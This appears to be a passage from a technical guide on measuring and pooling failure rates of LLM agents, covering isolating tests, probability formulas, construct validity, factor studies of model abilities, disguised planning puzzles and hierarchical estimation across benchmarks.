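Evaluators can recover some of the missing evidence by giving the agent a sound plan whenever its own plan fails and checking how well it carries out that plan. More generally, a test isolates one function when the evaluator supplies or fixes the work of the others. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) recommends separate tests of planning and execution because web agents performed differently on the two.

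An early example comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, who tested 18 language models on decisions for simulated household agents. They scored four parts of the work:

- turning an instruction into a formal goal
- dividing the goal into subgoals
- choosing a sequence of actions
- describing what each action requires and changes

The model did one part at a time, while existing data or conventional software did the rest. On BEHAVIOR, one of the two simulators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview scored almost the same on interpreting goals, at 82.7% and 81.6%. But o1-preview's action sequences completed 81% of the tasks and Claude's only 60%, so the gap in planning could not have come from misunderstood goals. The models received text descriptions of each scene, so the benchmark did not test visual perception.

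*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates the judgment that goes into AI research. On eight open-ended tasks, the model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The score compares how much computing time the model and the best human expert need to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

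In the five-function scheme, *TasteVal* holds most of the execution constant and measures planning and situation understanding together. Some differences between these two functions appear only in the transcripts. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between repeated runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for it, which is a weakness in understanding results rather than in planning. The score is also not a failure rate, because it does not count the model's decisions or how many of them were bad.

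*rTaste* (2026) comes closer to counting opportunities. A model proposes five inexpensive experiments, and a separate agent attempts all of them, including those the model ranked lowest. The evaluators can then judge every proposal by its result, not only those the model would have chosen to pursue.

An isolating test can give a misleading rate because the functions affect one another in real work. In BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o's action sequences completed 47% of the tasks when it received the correct goal, but 42% when it had to use its own interpretation of the goal. For the much weaker Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 10% to zero. An isolating test also shows little about recovery between functions, because an agent given correct inputs has no earlier mistake to notice and repair.

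Jaffe and Sherburn checked for this kind of distortion by letting Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. It scored 0.80 times the expert baseline, compared with 0.84 when the work was split. The similar scores are reassuring, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.67, and the check covered only one model. The agent also behaved differently when working alone, carrying out about three times as many training runs.

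Combining two operations can be harder for a model than doing either alone. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, which required neither planning nor outside knowledge. Models were much more accurate at looking up or adding alone than at the combined task. Most models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in the main comparison had made an error in more than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would take 69 turns for more than half the runs to contain an error. Testing each operation separately, or testing only the first turn, would have missed these failures.

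Isolation can also create failures that would not happen in normal use. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o's description of what it takes to plug in a device wrongly left out devices that have a switch but no plug. This error was harmless alongside GPT-4o's own description of switching a device on, which did not require the device to be plugged in. But when the researchers put a model's description of plugging in among otherwise correct ones, the error did matter, and the planning software found a solution for only 9% of the tasks in two categories.

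The supplied material may also make the job unrealistically easy. *TasteVal* normally gives the model a clear measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this measure on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline, and that of Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Still, an evaluator should record the completeness of the supplied inputs as a context factor.

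### From function rates to a task failure probability

If a task needs several functions and the failure of any one is fatal, the probability of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the failure probability of one function. The product is the probability that every function succeeds, provided the failures are independent. Four functions that each fail on 5% of tasks give 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

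The agent fails on 5% of tasks if the four functions always fail on the same ones, and on 20% if no two ever fail on the same task. Assuming independence therefore gives a failure rate close to the worst case. The main risk is that the functions tend to fail together, which would make the formula overestimate task failure.

A task that needs a function several times gets one term for each use. With failure rates of 7.5% per plan and 0.75% per call, a job with two plans and 40 calls fails with probability 1 − 0.925² × 0.9925⁴⁰, or about 37%, if failures are independent. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability could be anywhere from 7.5% to 45%.

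The NRC uses the same formula but defines its probabilities so that they need not be independent. For example, the probability for situation understanding is conditional on perception having succeeded, and the probability for planning is conditional on both having succeeded. The probability for coordination, which comes last, is conditional on each team having done its own part correctly. The formula is exact if every p is conditional on earlier success.

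Rates from isolating tests do not quite meet this condition, even though the agent receives correct inputs. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and each of four functions independently fails on half the hard tasks and never on the others. Each function would fail 5% of the time in an isolating test, so the formula would predict 18.5% task failure. The true figure is 9.4%, because the agent can fail only on the hard tasks, where at least one function fails 15 times out of 16. In complete runs, understanding would fail only 2.6% of the time after perception had succeeded, because the agent would already have failed at perception on many of the hard tasks. Conditional rates like this one would give the right answer for the same mix of tasks.

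Failures of one function can cluster too. The 60 execution errors in the earlier example would affect about 53 of the 200 runs if they were independent. If they occurred three to a run, they would affect only 20. An evaluator who knew only the 3% rate would then greatly overestimate the chance of failure on a task where a single error is fatal.

There is evidence that errors cluster. Wang and colleagues cite research on a GPT-4 coding agent whose attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. Difficult files could explain part of that difference. Sinha and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their own test by inserting errors into the record of a model's earlier answers. Accuracy on later turns fell as the inserted error rate rose. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, so how much later errors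 depend on earlier ones can vary between kinds of model.

The NRC models dependence by asking how the first failure changes the context of later actions. Evaluators can likewise treat an uncorrected error as a context factor and estimate separate rates for the steps before and after it. Wang and colleagues show why this matters using a model with illustrative numbers, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of becoming clean again at each step, about 60% survive. The error rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator could not tell the two agents apart from that rate alone.

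A basic check is to apply the formula to the tasks that supplied the rates. In the first example, it predicts that 14.2% of runs will fail, but 30 of the 200 runs, or 15%, did. The gap arises because each failed run has only one main label, so the 15 execution failures all come from the 185 runs with a sound plan. Using 15/185 as the probability of an execution failure gives exactly 15%. If far fewer runs fail than the formula predicts, failures probably coincide, and the evaluator should label every error in a sample of runs to find which occur together.

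## Testing whether a function holds together in language models

An evaluator can calculate a planning failure rate from any set of labelled traces, but the rate is only useful on a new task if planning is one ability in practice. An agent that plans badly when it writes software might plan well when it books a trip. "Planning" would then cover two unrelated problems, and the average of the two failure rates would not describe how the agent plans on either task.

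A measurement has construct validity if it captures the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea because they cannot observe traits such as openness directly and have to infer them from people's answers and behaviour. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) sets out the two classic requirements. Tests of the same property should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other properties (discriminant validity).

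### A test to run before pooling

Suppose an evaluator measures how often 30 models fail at planning and at execution, on both coding and web tasks. This gives each model four failure rates, and the evaluator calculates how strongly each pair of rates correlates across the models. If the results resembled the invented ones below, the evaluator should not pool the rates.

| | Planning, code | Execution, code | Planning, web | Execution, web |
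|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning, code** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Execution, code** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Planning, web** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Execution, web** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

Planning failure rates in code correlate much more strongly with execution failure rates in code (0.8) than with planning failure rates on the web (0.3), so these failures group by domain rather than by function. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rate that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An assessor predicting models' planning failure rates on the web could account for 64% of the variation using their execution failure rates on the web, but only 9% using their planning failure rates in code. If the 0.8s and 0.3s were swapped, planning failure rates would correlate strongly across the two domains, and pooling by function would make sense.

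When every correlation is high, the models differ mainly in overall ability, and a single score might predict failures about as well as five function rates. If every correlation is low, the categories may be too broad, or the rates may just be noisy.

To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator needs the reliability of each rate, which is roughly how well it agrees with a second measurement of the same thing. One way to estimate it is to split the coding tasks at random into two halves and compare the planning rates, with an adjustment for the smaller number of tasks in each half. Noise shrinks a correlation as follows:

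observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one rate × reliability of the other)

If both reliabilities are 0.6, two perfectly correlated rates will show a correlation of only about 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.3 then corresponds to a true correlation of 0.5.

A sample of 30 models is also barely enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.8, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.07 to 0.60 and from about 0.62 to 0.90. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so 30 models provide less evidence than 30 unrelated ones would.

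Labelling can make two functions look more closely related than they are. If one analyst labels both planning and execution failures in the same coding runs and is stricter with some models, both failure rates will rise for those models. It is safer to measure planning failures on one set of coding tasks and execution failures on another, with different people labelling each set.

Even a perfect correlation doesn't mean the rates are equal. Every model could fail at planning ten times as often on web tasks as on coding tasks while the ranking of models stays the same. The evaluator would still need some web data to estimate the failure rate on web tasks.

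### What benchmark designers check

Published benchmarks provide little of this evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, 35% compared their benchmark with similar ones, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same articles agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

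Many benchmarks also mix functions. In 61% of the articles, the benchmark was meant to measure a combination of several abilities, and about a fifth of the benchmarks asked for at least some answers in a structured format such as JSON. If a model reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket, the benchmark then counts this execution failure as a reasoning failure. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries. They also recommend measuring each part of a composite ability separately, as a table of function rates requires.

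The choice of questions can narrow what a test measures without anyone noticing. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators and uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it will handle larger numbers. A planning benchmark can have the same defect if all its tasks happen to need short plans.

### What factor studies have found

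Researchers have looked for the structure of model abilities with factor analysis, a method that psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few hidden variables. The basic model is

x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of test scores, f is its shorter list of factor scores, and e is error. The numbers in L, called loadings, describe how strongly each test depends on each factor. If planning held together, planning tests from every domain would load heavily on one factor and execution tests would not.

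Two early studies found only partial support for human categories. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Burnell and colleagues, covered 29 models and 34 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. According to Kearns, the researchers labelled each task with a cognitive ability, then ran an analysis that was free to find its own factors. They named the three it produced language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Tasks labelled mathematical or inductive reasoning loaded on the reasoning factor, but those labelled deductive reasoning loaded on comprehension, along with general knowledge and common sense. The three-factor model fitted the data worse than social scientists normally accept, which the researchers expected with so few language models.

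Ilić and Gignac (2024) chose a set of human abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in advance and tested whether the scores of 591 open language models would group by those abilities. That structure did not fit the scores acceptably. A simpler statistical model did, with a general factor that influenced every test and one factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

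Later studies differ on how many abilities there are. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad factors such as "reasoning" and "language understanding" into several skills that behave differently, including understanding long documents. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a few skills explain a wide range of scores. These skills resemble mathematics, instruction following, common sense, and logical or linguistic reasoning. But *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

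Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of statistical method. Kearns analysed the scores of open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Kearns then included each model's size as a cause of its abilities and put the scores on a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom, so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. With these changes, the model produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variation, and a smaller one, which accounted for 14%.

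Kearns attributes this to separating size from ability. But the thesis also reports a version with the stretched scale and without model size, and its three main factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor almost by itself. The choice of scale matters for failure rates because they are often close to zero. A drop from 2% to 1% halves the number of failures but is a tiny change on an ordinary percentage scale, so evaluators should check whether their correlations still hold when they use log-odds.

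None of these studies measured the five functions separately in several domains. Their data are mostly scores on questions with fixed answers, which barely test execution and do not test coordination. The studies do show that human labels are a poor guide to which test scores will correlate, and that an evaluator could find one ability or several in similar data.

### How a general factor can mislead

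Almost any two abilities will correlate across language models, because the models differ in size, training and release date. Similarly, in a group of children aged six to sixteen, the fastest runners will tend to have the largest vocabularies, because older children do better at both. Among children of the same age, the relationship may disappear.

Suppose each failure rate correlates at 0.9 with overall ability and the rates have nothing else in common. Any two of them will then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Planning failures in code will correlate with perception failures on the web as strongly as with planning failures on the web, so the correlation between the two planning rates is not evidence that planning is one ability.

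An evaluator can remove the effect of overall ability by calculating a partial correlation. When both rates correlate at 0.9 with overall ability, the formula reduces to

partial correlation = (observed correlation − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81)

Suppose two planning tests each correlate 0.9 with overall ability. If they correlate 0.81 with each other, no correlation remains after controlling for overall ability. If they correlate 0.85, the remaining correlation is 0.21, and if they correlate 0.95, it is 0.74. Small differences between high correlations can therefore determine whether a function counts as a separate category, so the estimates need to be precise. Overall ability should also be measured with other tests, because controlling for a score that includes planning would remove part of the relationship the evaluator is looking for.

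In Kearns's data, adjusting for the number of parameters in each model lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size can still differ in the quality of their training, which could affect performance on every task.

A simpler check is to compare models of similar ability. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on reasoning and planning tasks that involve spatial problems, such as knots and enclosures. GPT-6 Astra scores highest on both, with 59.5% on reasoning and 49.8% on planning. Across Astra and five other models with published averages, the two scores correlate at about 0.97. Without Astra, the correlation drops to 0.78, because Astra's high scores had widened the range.

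Three of the other models have nearly the same reasoning average, with GPT-5.5 at 18.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 19.2% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 19.9%. Their planning averages are 8.0%, 4.2% and 5.4%, so GPT-5.5 succeeds at planning almost twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro despite a slightly lower reasoning score. This is some evidence that models with similar reasoning ability can differ in planning ability within a domain. It is not conclusive, since a model may also fail a planning episode by carrying out a good plan badly.

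### Planning puzzles in disguise

Planning puzzles allow a cleaner test because a researcher can change the wording of a puzzle without changing the plan that solves it. If a model's planning ability does not depend on vocabulary, its score should stay the same.

The best-known example uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a required stack. The hand can only lift a block that has nothing on top of it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such puzzles into a benchmark for language models, with software that checks every plan. In one example, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 solved it in six steps instead of four because it needlessly moved the red block to the table.

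Mystery Blocksworld is the Blocksworld puzzle in different words. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces the idea to Drew McDermott, who disguised a delivery problem by giving its actions and conditions unrelated names. In a sample from *HyperTree Planning* (2025), "object d craves object b" means that one block is on top of another, and a block with nothing on it has "province". The prompt still includes all the rules, so the change doesn't affect a conventional planning program.

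*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the models of the time on both versions of 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 much harder tasks from eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Its results now include models from 2026. The first three rows below come from the small puzzles and the other four from the harder tasks.

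| Model | Solved, ordinary wording | Solved, disguised wording | Disguised score as a share of ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 56% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 64% | 94% |

In 2024, a model's score on ordinary Blocksworld barely predicted its score on the disguised version. Claude 3 Opus solved more than half of the ordinary puzzles and none of the disguised ones. An evaluator who pooled the results under "planning" would have reported a failure rate of about 70%, far from the actual rate on either version.

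The gap has since narrowed a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the harder tasks in ordinary wording and 231 in disguise. A specialized program that won a main category in the 2023 International Planning Competition solved 234 in either form. The last column of the table is only a rough comparison, because the small puzzles were disguised with misleading words and the harder tasks with random strings. When the small puzzles used random strings, o1-preview scored 37%, which is 38% of its score in ordinary wording.

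Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had some help from memory, but recognizing the puzzles does not seem to explain its success. In its written reasoning, it often recognized four of the eight from their structure despite the disguise, and it could have seen similar ones in training. Corrêa and colleagues found that it lost only seven tasks in total on the four puzzles it never recognized, the same number as on the four it did.

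Gemini 3 Pro also did well on another disguised planning problem. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract graph problem that didn't mention blocks or stacking. With ordinary wording, the model found the shortest plan for some puzzles with more than 100 goal blocks. In the graph version, it began to fail intermittently at about 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150. The researchers note that the problem is much less commonly presented as a graph, so unfamiliarity may be part of the reason.

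#### Which function the disguise affects

A model may score lower on disguised puzzles because it misunderstood the rules, which would be a failure of situation understanding rather than planning. When Valmeekam and colleagues added a translation of the disguised words to the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the puzzles, so unfamiliar words were not its only problem.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found a related pattern in a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1 was usually right when asked what the disguised words stood for, and it planned well once the puzzle used the model's own translations. It often failed when it had to plan directly with the disguised words. Separate tests of understanding and planning would not have revealed this weakness. The same is true of the word-and-number experiment by Sinha and colleagues,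 where models did each operation well but struggled to combine them.

Execution may be involved too. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) changed the names in the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them changed and 40% with all of them changed. The model never refused to answer. Its additional failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. A forbidden action suggests a bad plan, but a malformed one may be a good decision that the model wrote down incorrectly. The score counts both as failures, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from planning.

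#### Differences between kinds of puzzle

The wording of a puzzle now affects models' performance less than it did, but the kind of puzzle still matters a lot. The table compares how two models in Corrêa and colleagues' study performed on Blocksworld and on Miconic, a puzzle about controlling an elevator. Each cell shows the number of tasks solved out of 45.

| Model | Elevator, ordinary | Elevator, disguised | Blocksworld, ordinary | Blocksworld, disguised |
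|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 10 | 28 | 25 |

GPT-5 is better at the elevator puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro is better at Blocksworld. The same pattern appears when the puzzles' wording is disguised, so familiar vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause. The two models seem to differ in how well they handle the structure of each puzzle. An evaluator who knew only their Blocksworld scores would wrongly expect Gemini 2.5 Pro to do better at the elevator puzzles.

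The seven language models in the study still rank in the same order by their totals on ordinary and disguised tasks, except that two tie at zero on the disguised ones. Planning performance is therefore fairly consistent across wordings and less consistent across kinds of puzzle. An evaluator could reasonably pool planning failures from differently worded versions of a task, but should keep separate estimates for tasks that need differently structured plans until there is evidence that the estimates agree.

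### The objection that human categories need not fit

The five functions come from research on people, and language models' abilities may divide differently. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) grouped benchmarks by the scores of more than 80 models and compared the groups with a classification of human abilities. Abilities that are similar in people did not always fall into the same group for the models. Similarly, Ilić and Gignac tried to fit human categories to 591 models and failed.

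Some critics doubt that such categories work even for people. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that research on human error relies too often on folk models, which are everyday ideas about the mind used as scientific explanations. Their main example is complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to trust automation too much. If a pilot overlooks an autopilot fault, blaming complacency explains nothing unless there is separate evidence that the pilot was complacent.

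Dekker and Hollnagel give three marks of a folk model:

- It replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into parts that researchers can measure.
- No observation could prove it wrong.
- People stretch it to situations that it was never meant to cover.

The explanation "the agent failed because of poor planning" is easy to misuse. An analyst may infer poor planning from the failure alone, explain any later success as a lucky plan, and then apply the label to every task the agent does.

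The criticism is weaker when the label has a definition that an analyst can check in the trace. For example, a failed run counts as a planning failure only if the plan was faulty, so an analyst can find evidence against the label. Dekker and Hollnagel suggest that researchers pay less attention to uncertain mental states and more to characteristics of performance, which is close to defining a function by its output. The criticism applies more strongly to the extra category for failures of motive, because that category depends on an inference about why the agent acted. A checkable definition also doesn't answer the third criticism, because an analyst could identify planning failures perfectly in code and on the web, and the failures in one could still be unrelated to those in the other.

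In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to the common view of people as components of work systems, which they trace to a mechanical analogy from the age of Newton. A function is not a component even in an AI agent, which does consist of components. The same model reads the page, interprets it and makes the plan, and a failure may depend as much on how the software presents the page as on the model. Context factors capture some of this, provided that analysts record them for successful runs as well as failed ones.

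### Judging a category by its predictions

A defender of the five functions can reply that a category does not have to match a mechanism. Insurers group drivers by age because age helps predict accidents, even if they don't know how much of the effect comes from inexperience and how much from risk-taking. Similarly, an assessor could use a model's planning failure rate on old tasks to forecast failures on a new one, whatever happens inside the model.

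This reply makes the functions easier to defend, but it also means that the evidence has to come entirely from predictions. An evaluator should write down in advance which failure rates ought to move together and how strongly, so that the result can count against a category. The evaluator should also compare the functions with simpler predictors, using tasks that played no part in estimating the rates. Labelling functions gains nothing if a model's overall score or its record in the same domain predicts its planning failures just as well.

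Experiments on a single model avoid distortion from differences in overall ability between models. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a checklist for reviewing its plans, and planning failures on coding tasks fall from 8% to 4% while misreadings stay at 3%. If planning holds together as a function, the checklist should also reduce planning failures on web tasks and leave misreadings there roughly unchanged. If it helps only with coding, planning failures in coding and web tasks probably need separate rates. Because a checklist may happen to suit programming, the evaluator would want to try several changes, including some that make planning harder, such as contradictory instructions or a tighter budget.

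Failed predictions are also useful because they show how to redraw the categories. If planning splits by domain, as in the invented table, the evaluator can pool planning and execution failures within code and treat web failures separately.

A model's internal mechanisms still affect how long a prediction about its failures will hold. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studied models trained on valid plans. In some cases, a model's internal activity distinguished valid actions from invalid ones even though the probabilities it assigned to its outputs did not. A forecast of failures is about outputs, but if the information is already inside the model, a modest change in training or prompting might remove those failures and make the forecast obsolete.

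Correlation test results can also go out of date. In 2024, a check on disguised puzzles would have found almost no relation between ordinary and disguised planning, but by 2026 the best model in Corrêa and colleagues' study did almost equally well on both. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the test with new models, even for a function that has already passed it.

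## Pooling failure rates across benchmarks and checking the gain

Once a function has passed such a test, an evaluator can use failures from familiar domains to estimate the failure rate in a new one. Suppose an agent has made 300 plans for coding and shopping tasks, and 20 of them were bad, a failure rate of 6.7%. The agent is about to handle invoices, and the evaluator can label only 20 invoice plans.

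### Three ways to use the earlier data

Without pooling, the evaluator ignores the 300 earlier plans. If none of the 20 invoice plans fails, the estimate is 0%. That is hardly credible, because zero failures in 20 plans is consistent with any failure rate up to about 14% at 95% confidence.

With complete pooling, the evaluator treats all 320 plans as one sample. The estimated failure rate is 6.3% if no invoice plan fails and only 7.8% if five do. Complete pooling makes sense only if planning for invoices is exactly as hard as planning for the earlier tasks.

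Partial pooling is a compromise. The evaluator keeps the earlier rate of 6.7% but gives it the weight of 30 plans instead of 300, because a coding plan is weaker evidence about invoices than an invoice plan is. This amounts to starting the count at 2 failures and 28 successes. Statisticians call that starting point a Beta(2, 28) prior, where a prior describes which rates are plausible before the new data arrive. The estimate is then

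(2 + new failures) / (30 + new plans)

| Method | Estimate after 0 failures in 20 | Estimate after 5 failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0% | 25% |
| Partial pooling | 4% | 14% |
| Complete pooling | 6.3% | 7.8% |

If no invoice plan fails, partial pooling gives a believable estimate and lowers the upper limit from about 14% to about 9%. If five fail, pooling lowers the estimated failure rate from 25% to 14%, which can hide a real danger. The raw 25% is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%), but it is still the better estimate if invoices need a different kind of planning. In that case, an assessor using the pooled rate for a job that needs five independent plans to succeed would predict failure 53% of the time instead of 76%, because the invoice plans were grouped in the wrong category.

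The evaluator can check for this problem before combining the data. Under the Beta(2, 28) prior, the probability of five or more failures in 20 plans is only about 3.5%, which is a good reason to examine the invoice failures separately.

Another safeguard is to include this doubt in the prior. Suppose the evaluator assigns an 80% probability to invoices resembling the earlier domains, and a 20% probability to the earlier data being irrelevant and every failure rate being equally plausible. If the invoice trials produce no failures, the estimate is still 4%. With five failures, it is 19% instead of 14%, because the probability that the earlier data are irrelevant has risen to 36%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) also uses mixtures of beta distributions for evaluations with few trials, mainly to analyse repeated tests of a single system.

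The weight of 30 depends on how much the true failure rate varies between domains. If r is the average rate and s is the standard deviation between domains, the weight is roughly r(1 − r)/s² − 1. A standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points gives a weight of about 30. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the weight would be about 155, and five failures in 20 would raise the estimate only to 9%. If it were 10 points, the weight would be about 5, and the same five failures would raise the estimate to 21%.

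An evaluator with data from only two earlier domains can hardly estimate this variation, so they have to choose the weight mostly by judgement. Ten plans from each of 30 domains would be a better basis for forecasting a new domain than 150 plans from each of two.

### Estimating many rates together

With data on several functions, domains and language models, an evaluator can estimate all the rates in one calculation. A simple formula is

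log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b + c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of failure at one opportunity and the other terms are as follows:

- a is the average for the function, such as planning.
- b is the adjustment for that function in a particular domain.
- c is the adjustment for that function in a particular language model.
- Each x is a context factor, equal to 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and w is the size of its effect.

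This model is hierarchical, meaning the domain adjustments come from a common distribution whose width is estimated from the data. If planning failure rates hardly differ between domains, the software pulls every b close to zero, which is almost complete pooling. If they differ widely, each domain keeps most of its own estimate. The estimate for a domain with 20 plans moves further towards the average than the estimate for one with 2,000.

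Each function needs its own adjustment for each domain. A single adjustment for "invoices" would imply that if planning is difficult in that domain, reading is too, which isn't necessarily true.

The left side of the formula is the logarithm of the odds, so context factors multiply the odds of failure. A failure rate of 6.7% means odds of 1 to 14. If unclear instructions double the odds, the failure rate becomes 2 in 16, or 12.5%. If a long document doubles them again, it becomes 4 in 18, or 22%. The NRC's formula, which adds effects, would give 18%. Some factors may reinforce each other more strongly than either formula predicts, as dim light and acceleration did for the pilots. Evaluators should therefore add a term for the combination when enough runs contain both factors.

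In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks. Their model has terms for the benchmark, the task, the language model and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the language model its tools and instructions. It does not separate cognitive functions, because the data record only whether each task succeeded.

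The researchers estimated how reliably such data can rank language models, on a scale where 1 means the ranking has no noise. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Adding tasks from the same benchmark helped much less, because a model that happens to suit that benchmark has the same advantage on every task. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks from a single benchmark would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

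This is good evidence for combining benchmarks, but an assessor needs a failure probability rather than a ranking. Hardy and colleagues found scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

Pooling also requires some overlap between data sets. If one laboratory tests only model A on coding and another tests only model B on invoices, nobody can tell whether a difference in failure rates comes from the models or the tasks. Hardy and colleagues point out that a prior can still produce an estimate, but it can't replace the missing evidence. In their data, nine models appear on every benchmark.

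Partial pooling can also help when one data set is small. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two models on three tasks, one of which has few questions. With a standard resampling method, the interval for the difference in average accuracy runs from −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points. This interval includes zero, so the method misses a real difference between the models. A hierarchical model with prior information reduces the noise from the small task.

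### Which conditions to record

Evaluators can adjust only for conditions that somebody recorded. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, and its results suggest what a record should contain.

| Condition | What to record | What Kapoor and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Name, version, tools and prompts | On one web benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another |
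| Reasoning effort | The setting and any limit on length | Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons |
| Model version | Exact version, provider and date | Some providers replaced a model's weights without notice |
| Obstacles | Crashes, missing files, blocked pages | On three benchmarks, agents met at least one in roughly 40% of failed tasks |
| Instructions | The full text from every source | A benchmark asked for a blank answer when information was missing, but the scaffold asked for an answer and a warning flag |
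| Access to answers | Whether the agent could look them up | In eight cases on one benchmark, agents found the correct answer online |

We can't tell from the 40% figure for obstacles how much they raise the failure rate unless we also know how often agents met them in successful runs. If obstacles were just as common in those runs, they may have had little effect.

Pooling needs particular care when scaffolds differ, because a failure rate measured with one scaffold may deserve much less weight when the same model runs in another. Hardy and colleagues found that reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked complete systems, each consisting of a model and its scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked the models alone. They also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, with results ranging from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web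 benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) reports more encouraging results on coding tasks. Ge and colleagues gave each model and scaffold its own ability score, then added the two to predict how new combinations would perform. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. On SWE-bench Verified, their method reached 0.930, compared with 0.949 when the data included the new combinations.

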